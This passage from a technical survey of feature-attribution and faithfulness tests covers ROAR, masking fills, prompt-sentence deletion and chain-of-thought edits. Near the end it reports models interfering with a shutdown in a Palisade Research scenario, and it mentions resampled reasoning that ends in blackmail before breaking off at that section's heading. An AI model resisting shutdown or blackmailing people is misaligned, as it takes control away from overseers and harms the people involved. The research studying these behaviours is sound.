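| Guided Backprop | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 69.2 | 39.2 | 10.4 |

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than random removal on all three datasets, except that Guided Backprop did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad mostly did worse than random too. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly did best. Like SmoothGrad, both start from noisy copies of the picture, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring a single map without the noisy copies was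 only slightly better than random.

### The 16-feature test

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data. Each example had 16 features that shared a source of noise, and only four of them also carried the signal that determined the label. The researchers used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 features without the signal first. When they removed features without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone, leaving only the four that carried the signal.

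They conclude that only retraining exposed the bad ranking. The ranking was bad as a guide to which features carry the signal, but the original model almost certainly used the other 12 as well. It could use them to subtract noise from the four that carry the signal, much as the body-weight model subtracted the weight of people's clothes. Replacing the 12 with a constant would then spoil its output. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features with one another. So the test without retraining detected the original model's reliance on the 12 features, while ROAR measured which features in the data carry the signal.

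### What retraining can hide

ROAR never tests the model that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This inference is reasonable when the original model was accurate and the remaining pixels can't replace the information that was removed. But if accuracy doesn't fall, the original model may still have relied on the removed pixels.

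In the copied-feature example, a retrained model can switch from x₁ to its copy x₂, so a correct map that ranks x₁ first gets the same result as a wrong one that ranks x₂ first. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and recommend removing features in several stages and looking for a sudden drop. A sudden drop would show that some features were redundant, but not which copy the original model used.

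The shape of the mask can also reveal the label. If a map traces a heron accurately, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a heron-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. The network's accuracy then stays high, so the map gets a bad score. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, credit Rong and colleagues with identifying this leak in 2022. Rong and colleagues' benchmark, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the outline harder to see by filling the removed pixels with noisy values interpolated from their neighbours.

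### Why blurry maps score well

The arrangement of the removed pixels affects the result even when the map contains no information about the model. Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when half of the pixels were removed at scattered points, but 28% accurate when half of the picture was removed as one solid rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. Scattered removal leaves neighbouring pixels that carry much the same information, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

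This suggested a way to improve a map's score without improving the map. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps slightly, which makes the removed areas more compact. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, blurring can't add information about the model because it uses only the map. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The comparisons covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three amounts of removal. Replacing each value in the map with the highest value nearby worked almost as well, improving the ROAR score in 74 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76.

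They also give a two-feature example in which maps with no information about the model get the better score. The label always equals x₁, and x₂ is a coin toss. The maps mark x₁ as important for half the models and x₂ for the other half. After retraining, accuracy is 50% (chance) if x₁ was removed and 100% if x₂ was removed, for an average of 75%. If a processing step then changes every map to mark x₁, the average falls to 50%. Under ROAR, this counts as an improvement, although the maps no longer differ between models.

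The 81 comparisons count only the direction of each change, and some changes were small. They also don't show that blurring made the maps worse, since a lightly blurred map may keep nearly everything useful. But they cast doubt on the large margins in the original ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the picture. Their random control also removed scattered pixels, so a method could beat it partly because its masks were compact. A random solid block would have been a much harder control to beat. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's masks are alongside its ROAR score.

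### Negative scores, and keeping instead of removing

Cai and colleagues offer another reason why integrated gradients and similar methods did so badly. These methods give some pixels negative scores, and ROAR removes the highest scores first, so strongly negative pixels stay until the end. Many of them are part of the object. Suppose a patch of fur raises the raw score for "terrier" from 0 to 1 and the raw score for "pomeranian" from 0 to 2. The probability of "terrier" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so the patch counts against "terrier" even though it raised that label's raw score. If the fur stays in the picture, a retrained network can use it to recognise terriers.

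Cai and colleagues therefore compared ROAR with the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest. The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Test | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked removed (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
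| Highest-ranked kept (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

Integrated gradients comes last in the first test and first in the second. Black pixels probably account for much of the 97.0. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels a score of zero, so ROAR removes them before any pixel with a negative score. The 10% of pixels that remain may then be almost all pen strokes.

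The researchers prefer the second test because its results match the theoretical prediction that integrated gradients should beat SmoothGrad, which should beat plain gradients. This is a weak argument for a benchmark, since a benchmark should test whether the theory is right. Keeping pixels may also have the opposite bias from removing them. In Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet results, VarGrad did best when they removed the top 90% of pixels, but when they kept only the top 10%, it scored below random, 53.4% against 63.6%. A few scattered pixels can preserve a rough version of the whole picture, while one compact patch can't.

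Cai and colleagues' other change, which is more useful for explaining a particular model, is to freeze the original network and retrain only its last layer on a tenth of the training pictures. The features the network extracts stay the same, and the test runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. For each method, they compared accuracy when keeping the top-ranked pixels with accuracy when removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. On ImageNet, the gap for integrated gradients was 21.5 for a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 for Swin-T, a transformer. The Swin-T result contradicts the researchers' expectations, which is some evidence that the test doesn't simply return the ranking they wanted. It also means that a method that works on one network may not work on another.

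### Forty versions of the same test

Other researchers keep the original model unchanged and try to make the masking more reliable. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) first measured how much the choice of masking affects the results of pixel flipping, which is another name for deletion tests in either order. They combined five fills, four patch sizes and two differently trained ResNet-50 networks into 40 versions of the test, and ran each on 100 ImageNet photographs.

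The test produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when the most important patches were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first. In one comparison of three methods, with two fills and both removal orders, integrated gradients came first in two of the four set-ups and last in the other two. A researcher who wanted to promote a method could probably find a version of the test that ranks it first.

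The fill used for masked patches mattered most. Blücher and colleagues rated each version of the test by masking patches at random and recording how quickly the score for the original label fell. When the score fell fastest, a random ranking beat established attribution methods in both removal orders. This is a useful warning sign, because a test that ranks random scores above established methods can't be measuring the quality of explanations.

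The speed of that fall also limits what each removal order can show. If the average score under random removal is 0.1, a perfect map can lower it by at most 0.1 when the most important patches go first. When the least important go first, a perfect map can raise it by up to 0.9. Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two:

symmetric relevance gain = (average score, least important first) − (average score, most important first)

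For the dog, this is 0.71 − 0.35 = 0.36. A random ranking scores zero on average. Across the 40 versions, the combined measure reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and these differed only in how they ordered neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

Rankings can be consistent and still be wrong, because the subtraction cancels a distortion only if it affects both orders equally. In the pale wall example, painting the wall black lowers the score wherever the wall comes in the ranking. A map that ranks the wall first makes the score fall early in one order and late in the other, so the distortion improves both halves of the measure.

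### Realistic fills

FUD, a method from Zhu and colleagues, removes the pixels that a map ranks lowest and measures how much of the classifier's confidence remains. It fills in the missing pixels with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and leaves the kept pixels unchanged. Good infill can restore what the tester removed, so FUD also steers the new pixels away from anything that would support the predicted label.

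They tested 11 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks. They measured how unnatural the altered pictures looked by using a detector to distinguish them from real photographs, where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With ResNet-50, the detector scored 0.90 on pictures from ordinary insertion and deletion tests, 0.71 on ROAD's and 0.69 on FUD's. FUD's pictures were much harder to distinguish from real photographs than blacked-out ones were, but only slightly harder than ROAD's.

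The new fill changed the ranking considerably. ISA came first by insertion score but tenth of 11 by FUD, while BIG, a variant of integrated gradients, rose from fifth to first. Zhu and colleagues consider FUD's ranking more trustworthy, partly because confidence fell more smoothly as they removed pixels. But confidence can fall smoothly even when the ranking is wrong. FUD also steers the fill against the predicted label, so some of the fall in confidence may come from the new pixels rather than the loss of the old ones. FUD takes about four seconds per image at the quality used in the paper, whereas painting pixels black is almost instant.

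### Adversarial fills

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, mask a feature by replacing its value with the one from an altered copy of the input. They make the copy by changing every feature slightly, in whatever direction increases the model's error, until accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. This method avoids black patches and doesn't require a generative model.

They compared AIM with zeros and with a version of ROAD's interpolation on nine datasets of images, sounds and brain recordings. For each of six kinds of input feature, they identified the attribution method that ranked as most faithful under each type of masking. Zeros and interpolation gave the same top method for four of the six kinds, but the top method under AIM always differed from both. On images, the top method was SmoothGrad-CAM++ under AIM and Grad-CAM under the other two. On sound spectrograms, the top methods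 under zeros and interpolation were among the worst under AIM.

Hsieh and colleagues support AIM with two checks. The first uses random scores, so removing the "most important" features first should have the same effect as removing the "least important" first. The gap between the two was generally closer to zero with AIM than with the other fills. The second check compares the rankings of attribution methods from the two removal orders. AIM produced the closest agreement between the two rankings in 30 of 48 configurations. Hsieh and colleagues warn that such agreement doesn't guarantee an unbiased test.

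AIM also differs from removal because an adversarial change can leave a picture looking almost the same. The result therefore shows where a small, targeted change most disrupts the classifier's prediction. This matters for security, but changing pixels that a classifier barely uses on ordinary photographs can still mislead it easily. The changes are also built from gradients, which may favour gradient-based attribution methods.

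Neither FUD nor AIM has been checked by its inventors on a model known to rely on a particular feature. One such check would use a model that relies on a planted watermark. A good benchmark should score maps that highlight the watermark higher than maps that miss it.

### What a benchmark win means for one explanation

A benchmark averages over many inputs, so the winning method can still give the worse explanation of a particular output. Suppose method A has a deletion average of 0.20 on 600 photographs and 0.45 on another 400, while method B has 0.35 on both groups. Method A wins overall, 0.30 to 0.35, but B has the better average on the second group. The overall averages don't show which group a new photograph belongs to.

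A tester can compute a deletion curve for one input and use it to rate a single explanation, which is impossible with ROAR because it needs a mask for every training picture. To guard against distortion, the tester should compare the curve with curves for random rankings that use patches of the same size and shape, then repeat the test with a different fill. If masking in the explanation's order still lowers the score much faster than masking in random order, the explanation highlights features that matter to this output under those replacements. It may still miss others, especially redundant ones.

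Most of the curve is unnecessary for testing a specific claim. If the claim is that the label "dog" depends on region 2, the relevant evidence is the fall from 0.90 to 0.35 when the tester covers that region, together with the results for other regions and other fills. A benchmark win by the method that produced the map adds little support.

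## Removing parts of a language model's prompt

A tester can check whether a language model's response depends on one sentence of its prompt by deleting the sentence and running the model again. This resembles covering region 2 of the dog photograph, but it is harder because sentences depend on one another and a long written response has no obvious single score like the one for "dog".

Deleting part of a prompt can change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text stating that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie turns the last sentence into a claim about John. Deleting an instruction such as "Answer only yes or no" can change even more, because it gives the model a different task.

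Deleting single words also often breaks the grammar. Shilpika and colleagues avoid this by averaging over every token that could fill the gap. But they weight each token by the probability the model assigns it given the words on both sides, so their method is a form of conditional replacement and can hide the model's reliance on the deleted word.

### Choosing a score for the response

After removing part of the prompt, a researcher can keep the original response fixed and measure how much its log-probability falls, or let the model write many new responses and count how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a shop's model answers complaints and can write only three replies. The table shows their probabilities with the full prompt and after deleting one of two instructions.

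| Reply | Full prompt | Without "Address the customer by name" | Without "We refund within 30 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, using the name | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Refund, no name | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| No refund | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Drop in log-probability of the first reply** | – | 2.30 | 0.29 |
| **Drop in refund rate** | – | 0 | 0.40 |

If the model happened to write the first reply, the log-probability score ranks the instruction about names far above the refund rule, even though that instruction has no effect on whether customers get their money back. Someone who wants to know why the shop pays refunds needs to measure the refund rate instead.

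Measuring rates precisely takes many replies. With 100 replies per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 0.8 is about 0.06, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 couldn't be distinguished from chance variation. Detecting it reliably takes a thousand or more replies per prompt. Measuring log-probabilities takes only one run, but some companies don't reveal them.

Long responses also complicate the measurement because log-probabilities add up over tokens, so *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the average per token. It also generates a new response and measures how similar that response is in meaning to the original. This comparison is closer to counting behaviours, but a similarity score doesn't single out the behaviour the tester cares about.

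A fixed response can also contain the deleted information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a response that first gives a man's birth year, 1990, and then his age, 34. Deleting the birth year from the prompt barely affects the probability of "34", because "1990" is still in the response. Responses with long written reasoning have this problem throughout. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a score that counted only direct contributions to the answer ranked a crucial image patch, showing an officer's cap, 164th of 176. A score that also counted contributions through the written reasoning ranked it second.

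### Sentences, words and other models

Outsiders can't examine the internals of most widely used models, so they often study an open model and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from four families. The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. The researchers made 27,516 deletions across 3,270 prompts, removing one sentence at a time, and recorded the change in each model's log-odds, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's changes that is explained by a linear function of the other model's changes.

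The median r² between models was 0.451 for sentences, with pairs ranging from 0.031 to 0.826. For a sample of 10,000 single-word deletions, the median was 0.168, close to the 0.175 obtained by shuffling the sentence effects. Repeating the measurements gave at least 0.913. Word deletions may have a different noise floor, but 0.168 is low enough that a word's effect in one model is poor evidence about its effect in another.

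The effects of removing a sentence carried over best from Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to GPT-4o when one sentence strongly supported the answer. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, the sentence with the largest effect on Qwen also had the largest effect on GPT-4o 82% of the time. Choosing a sentence at random would have matched 29% of the time, and a simple rule based on shared words 63%. In the other prompts, Qwen's top sentence matched GPT-4o's 47% of the time.

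Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models which agree on the answer often disagree on why, because the median r² between models was higher for answers, at 0.718, than for deletion effects. Much of this gap comes from pooling questions whose answer is "true" with those whose answer is "false". Models that answer correctly give high log-odds to one kind and low to the other, which raises the r² for answers even if the models agree on little else. Among the "true" questions, the medians were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for deletion effects. Among the "false" questions, they were 0.407 and 0.429.

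Similar attention patterns would have been misleading evidence that the models relied on similar parts of the prompt. Average attention to each part of the prompt had a median r² of 0.904 between models, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another model's deletion effects (r² of 0.002).

### Deleting many sentences at random

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, scores each sentence of a prompt by deleting many at once:

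1. Delete each sentence with probability one half and measure the probability, p, of the original response. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
2. Convert each p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts this value from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the scores.

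In one example, only two of the prompt's 98 sentences mattered much, and 32 runs were enough to find them. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total. The method resembles LIME but weights every altered copy of the prompt equally, so a score describes a sentence's effect when about half of the others are missing.

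Deleting random combinations of sentences helps with redundancy, but less so as the number of copies grows. Suppose m sentences state the same fact, and the response is certain if at least one remains and impossible otherwise. In a plain linear fit to the probabilities, each sentence's coefficient is (1/2)ᵐ⁻¹, the chance that all the other copies are missing. With two copies, each scores 0.5, whereas deleting one at a time would give both 0. With five copies, each scores only 0.06, and ContextCite's penalty could reduce that to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear formula may fail when information is repeated, and suggest checking its predictions on deletions left out of the fit.

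On three datasets, deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the response's log-probability at least as much as deleting those chosen by attention, gradients, semantic similarity or deleting one sentence at a time. In prompt injection attacks, where a document contains text meant to take over the model's response, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. Successful injections are easy to identify, though, because one short passage causes the response and nothing else in the prompt would have the same effect.

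### Facts the model already knows

A sentence in the prompt can score low because it is irrelevant or because the model would have given the same answer from memory. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this by fine-tuning three models on cybersecurity documents. They then wrote prompts for 1,987 questions. Each prompt combined three passages from those documents with three that the models hadn't seen in fine-tuning.

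Fine-tuning lowered the scores from ContextCite and from two later methods that also use the response's log-probability. For these three and a fourth method, each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning overlapped by 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. When the researchers adapted the methods to identify which passages the model had already learnt, the best was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

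Trinh and colleagues regard the changed scores as unfaithful because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That is reasonable for a reader looking for evidence that the answer is true. But a score meant to measure what the model's response depends on should fall once the model can give the same response without the passage.

Changing a fact in the retrieved passages can reveal more than deleting it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value is following the passages, and one that repeats the original is answering from memory. Among the cases they could classify, the share answered from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89%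 to 100% of the answers from memory still cited a passage.

Given one answer from each of the two groups, the effect of deleting single passages ranked them correctly only 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Deletion shows whether the model needs the passage, but the swap is what shows which source it follows when they conflict.

Swapping in a false date can also distort the result, because the date may be implausible. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original date in 4.6% of cases when the false one was 2 to 5 years away, but in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false date, gave a different date as correct and disputed the source. An early version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

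### Faithfulness for a stated family of changes

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make the choice of change part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a given model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** For every intervention in the family, the effect that the scores predict is within ξ of the observed effect.
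- **Validity.** The model's training covered the inputs that the interventions produce. For masking, this means that the model saw masked contexts in training.

Under the "either" rule, whether the scores are faithful depends on which removals the family includes. Removing either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, so both features score 0. These scores predict every single removal perfectly, so they are faithful for that family even with ξ = 0. If the family also includes removing both features, the scores predict a drop of 0 but the output falls by 1, so they are not faithful for any ξ below 1.

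Madsen and colleagues trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens so that it would meet the validity condition. The mask token therefore appears in the model's training data. The model being explained is also the one people use, which answers the usual objection to retraining a model just to explain it. However, training on randomly masked tokens doesn't guarantee that the model will behave sensibly when a whole instruction is missing, and it doesn't solve the problem of redundancy.

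The validity condition also excludes some useful tests, such as checking how a model copes with corrupted characters that its training data never contained.

### Answering with an input missing

Testers can also remove a whole input, such as the image in a question about an image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks without the images and without telling the models that they were missing. The models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy.

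These percentages don't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. On MMMU-Pro, a test with four options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of questions correctly without images and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, it kept 23 of 51 points, or 45%. That is still a lot for a test of visual understanding. Models can also answer many questions in other benchmarks without the images. On AI2D, a collection of questions about diagrams, *MMGist* (2026) reports a text-only accuracy of 66.7%.

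The way a tester removes the image also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. An auditor who used only that version of the test would underestimate how much the model can infer from the text.

These results show that the text is often sufficient, but they don't show that the model ignores the image when it has one. If asked the color of a banana without a picture of it, a model will probably answer "yellow". A tester can check whether the model uses the picture by showing it a green banana. GPT-5.1's 28-point gain on MMMU-Pro shows that it uses images for some questions, and Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim otherwise.

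*Seeing without Looking* (2026) goes further, with a section titled "Vision is not Needed". It reports that randomly dropping 75% of the image tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains. But the remaining quarter may still show most of the objects, just as retrained networks could classify photographs with 90% of the pixels missing. The result shows that image tokens are redundant for this task, but not that the model can do without them.

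Language models can also pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the answer options, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a school science test. Some of this success came from shallow cues. For a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" as the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed it to "gas stove", the model no longer found the right answer.

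In other cases, the models' written reasoning tried to reconstruct the missing question. For ARC, these guesses matched the original question 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. Written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence. Still, working out a question from its options requires some of the knowledge that the test measures, so success without the question doesn't always mean the test or model is faulty.

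*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested whether models ignore a part of the input they could do without. On SNLI's sentence pairs, a model trained on the second sentence alone was 70% accurate, compared with 91% for a model trained on both. The researchers chose examples that simpler models could get right from cues in the second sentence or in individual words, then rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the first sentence would keep its old answer and be wrong, but the full model was 76% to 90% accurate for five of the six kinds of label change. It was only 42% accurate when the label changed from "neutral" to "entailment", so the cues still mattered in some cases.

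*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated this kind of test on more tasks and datasets and found, less reassuringly, that models trained on full inputs may still rely on one part alone, depending on the task and the data. A tester therefore has to change the supposedly ignored part for the specific model and task being studied.

### Swapping names and clarifying instructions

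Swapping part of a prompt is often better than deleting it. For example, when a model screens job applications, an application without a name is unusual, and comparing it with a named one wouldn't show whether the model treats groups differently. Replacing the name with one associated with another group tests that directly.

The rest of the prompt must be realistic too. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks studied hiring decisions by models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction against bias was enough to remove it. The limit on acceptances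 may partly explain the gap between groups, because a model that accepts nearly everyone can't favour one group by much.

A difference after a name swap shows that the decision depends on the name, but a name can suggest more than race and gender. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) lists age, class and region among the other possible signals. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any one name, but doesn't help if the groups' names also differ in the class they suggest. Karvonen and Marks provide a further check by neutralising directions in the models' internal activity that correlate with race and gender. This reduced the differences to below 2.5% in every case, which supports the view that information about race and gender caused most of the gap, although the same directions could also carry information about class. None of this evidence shows why the models favoured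 some candidates, but it is possible to show unequal treatment without identifying a motive.

In a scenario from Palisade Research, which studies risky AI behaviour, a model works on a series of maths problems and learns that its computer is about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on working. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), suspected that the models put the task first because the prompt didn't make clear which instruction took priority, rather than to preserve themselves. When they added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

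Deleting the maths task would have been less informative, because it would have removed both the conflict between the instructions and any reason to keep working. The clarification leaves the task and the shutdown in place. If a strong drive to survive had caused the resistance, one sentence about priorities probably wouldn't have ended it. The result is still consistent with a weak drive that gives way to clear instructions. To test for one, a researcher could keep the ambiguous wording but have the shutdown stop another program that the task needs. If the models interfered just as often, the threat to the model itself would be unlikely to explain their behaviour.

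## Removing and rewriting steps in a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A tester can delete or change parts of this text and see whether the answer changes. Some researchers hope to monitor chains of thought for signs of bad intentions, which works only if the text is connected with what the model does next. Edits can reveal such a connection, but a model that keeps writing after an edit can undo the edit.

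### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

The best-known tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. In the truncation test, they cut a chain after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. In the corruption test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model wrote the rest of the chain from there. For example, one question required calculating 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%, but the altered sentence used 20% instead of 24%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

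In the table, the truncation and corruption scores are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut or altered the chain of thought.

| Task | Truncation | Corruption | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
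| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Removing the whole chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so it must have introduced almost as many errors as it corrected.

The corruption scores are higher than the truncation scores on all eight tasks. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because the model writes a new ending after each inserted mistake, and a new ending can change the answer even when no mistake was inserted. A fairer baseline would have the model write a new ending after the original, unaltered sentence.

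Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole chain with rows of dots. This didn't improve accuracy over answering with no chain, which suggests that the benefit of reasoning doesn't come only from the extra computation. Paraphrasing the start of the chain left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against the wording carrying hidden information.

On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most tasks. But truncation tests only whether the text is necessary, and a larger model may use the text even when it could find the answer without it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning, and they offered each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

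*LIFT* (2025) turns truncation into a score for each step:

truncation score = (log-probability of the answer given the full chain) − (log-probability given only the steps before this one)

Truncation avoids the confusion that an altered step can cause when later steps contradict it, but it scores a step together with everything after it. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90 with the full chain, 0.85 with the first three steps and 0.30 with the first two. If the score is the drop in the natural log of that probability, step 3 scores 1.10 and step 4 scores 0.06. We have to compare the two scores to see that step 3 itself made most of the difference.

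*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) used similar tests on models that split a question into smaller questions. Corrupting this kind of reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought.

### How models respond to an edited step

Editing a model's written reasoning is like masking part of a photograph, because it removes information and also creates an input that the model might never have produced. Newer models often detect these edits. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit at five points in the reasoning of nine models. They used 600 maths problems that all the models could solve, plus science and logic questions, and let each model continue eight times after each edit.

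In most cases, nearly all the problems still had at least five correct continuations out of eight. After a paragraph about slavery appeared in the middle of a maths problem, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and went back to looking for a two-digit number. It also wrote "Wait" after a correct step that another model had written, then checked and accepted it. Expressions of doubt made up about 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning. Their share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

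An expression of doubt in the text seems to help models recover from edits to their reasoning. On the logic questions, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after some of the edits. When the edit was an unrelated train of thought early in the chain, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems with mostly correct continuations by about 20 percentage points.

An edit can change a model's reasoning substantially even when the answer stays the same. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's reasoning 167% longer on average, but a tester who recorded only the answers would conclude that the edit had almost no effect.

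Paraphrasing, by contrast, halved the rate of doubt, and when it came early, it shortened the reasoning of several models by about 60%. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, unlike in the 2023 experiment. The paraphrase kept the content but removed the hesitations that lead a model to check its work, so the fall in accuracy is not evidence of a hidden code. The four-sentence chains from 2023 probably contained few hesitations to remove.

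A model's internal activity partly indicates whether it will recover from an inserted error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a simple classifier applied to this activity correctly identified at least 98.6% of the runs that recovered. But it also labelled between 34% and 70% of the failed runs as recoveries, so it could not reliably predict failure.

Repetition is another reason why removing one step often has little effect. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied maths problems that five models usually got wrong without reasoning. They took the shortest opening part of each chain that was enough for the right answer, then removed steps while the answer stayed right in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text stayed reasonably probable. On average, 18%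 to 31% of the steps remained when gradients determined the order of removal, and 22% to 33% remained when the order was random. Many different small sets of steps must therefore be sufficient, and a step missing from one set may belong to another.

### Resampling instead of editing

A tester can avoid writing anything by letting the model write again from a chosen point. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that one chain of thought is only a single draw from the many that a model could have written, so a claim about causes needs many draws. To measure the effect of a sentence, they keep everything before it and let the model write a new continuation 100 times. They then compare the continuations that begin with a different idea with those that follow the original sentence:

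importance = KL divergence of (outcomes when a different idea replaces the sentence) from (outcomes when the sentence stays)

Importance is the same divergence used to measure missingness bias. Suppose 60% of continuations end in blackmail when the sentence stays and 40% do when a sentence with a different idea replaces it. The importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.08. To decide whether two sentences express different ideas, a language model converts each into a list of numbers, and the ideas count as different if the similarity between the lists is below the median.

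The model may return to the original idea a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues also count how many removals an idea survives, which they call its resilience:

1. Let the model write again from the sentence onwards.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, add one to the count and repeat from that sentence.
4. Stop when no similar sentence appears, or when the count reaches a fixed limit.

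They then calculate a second version of importance, using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

### The blackmail scenario

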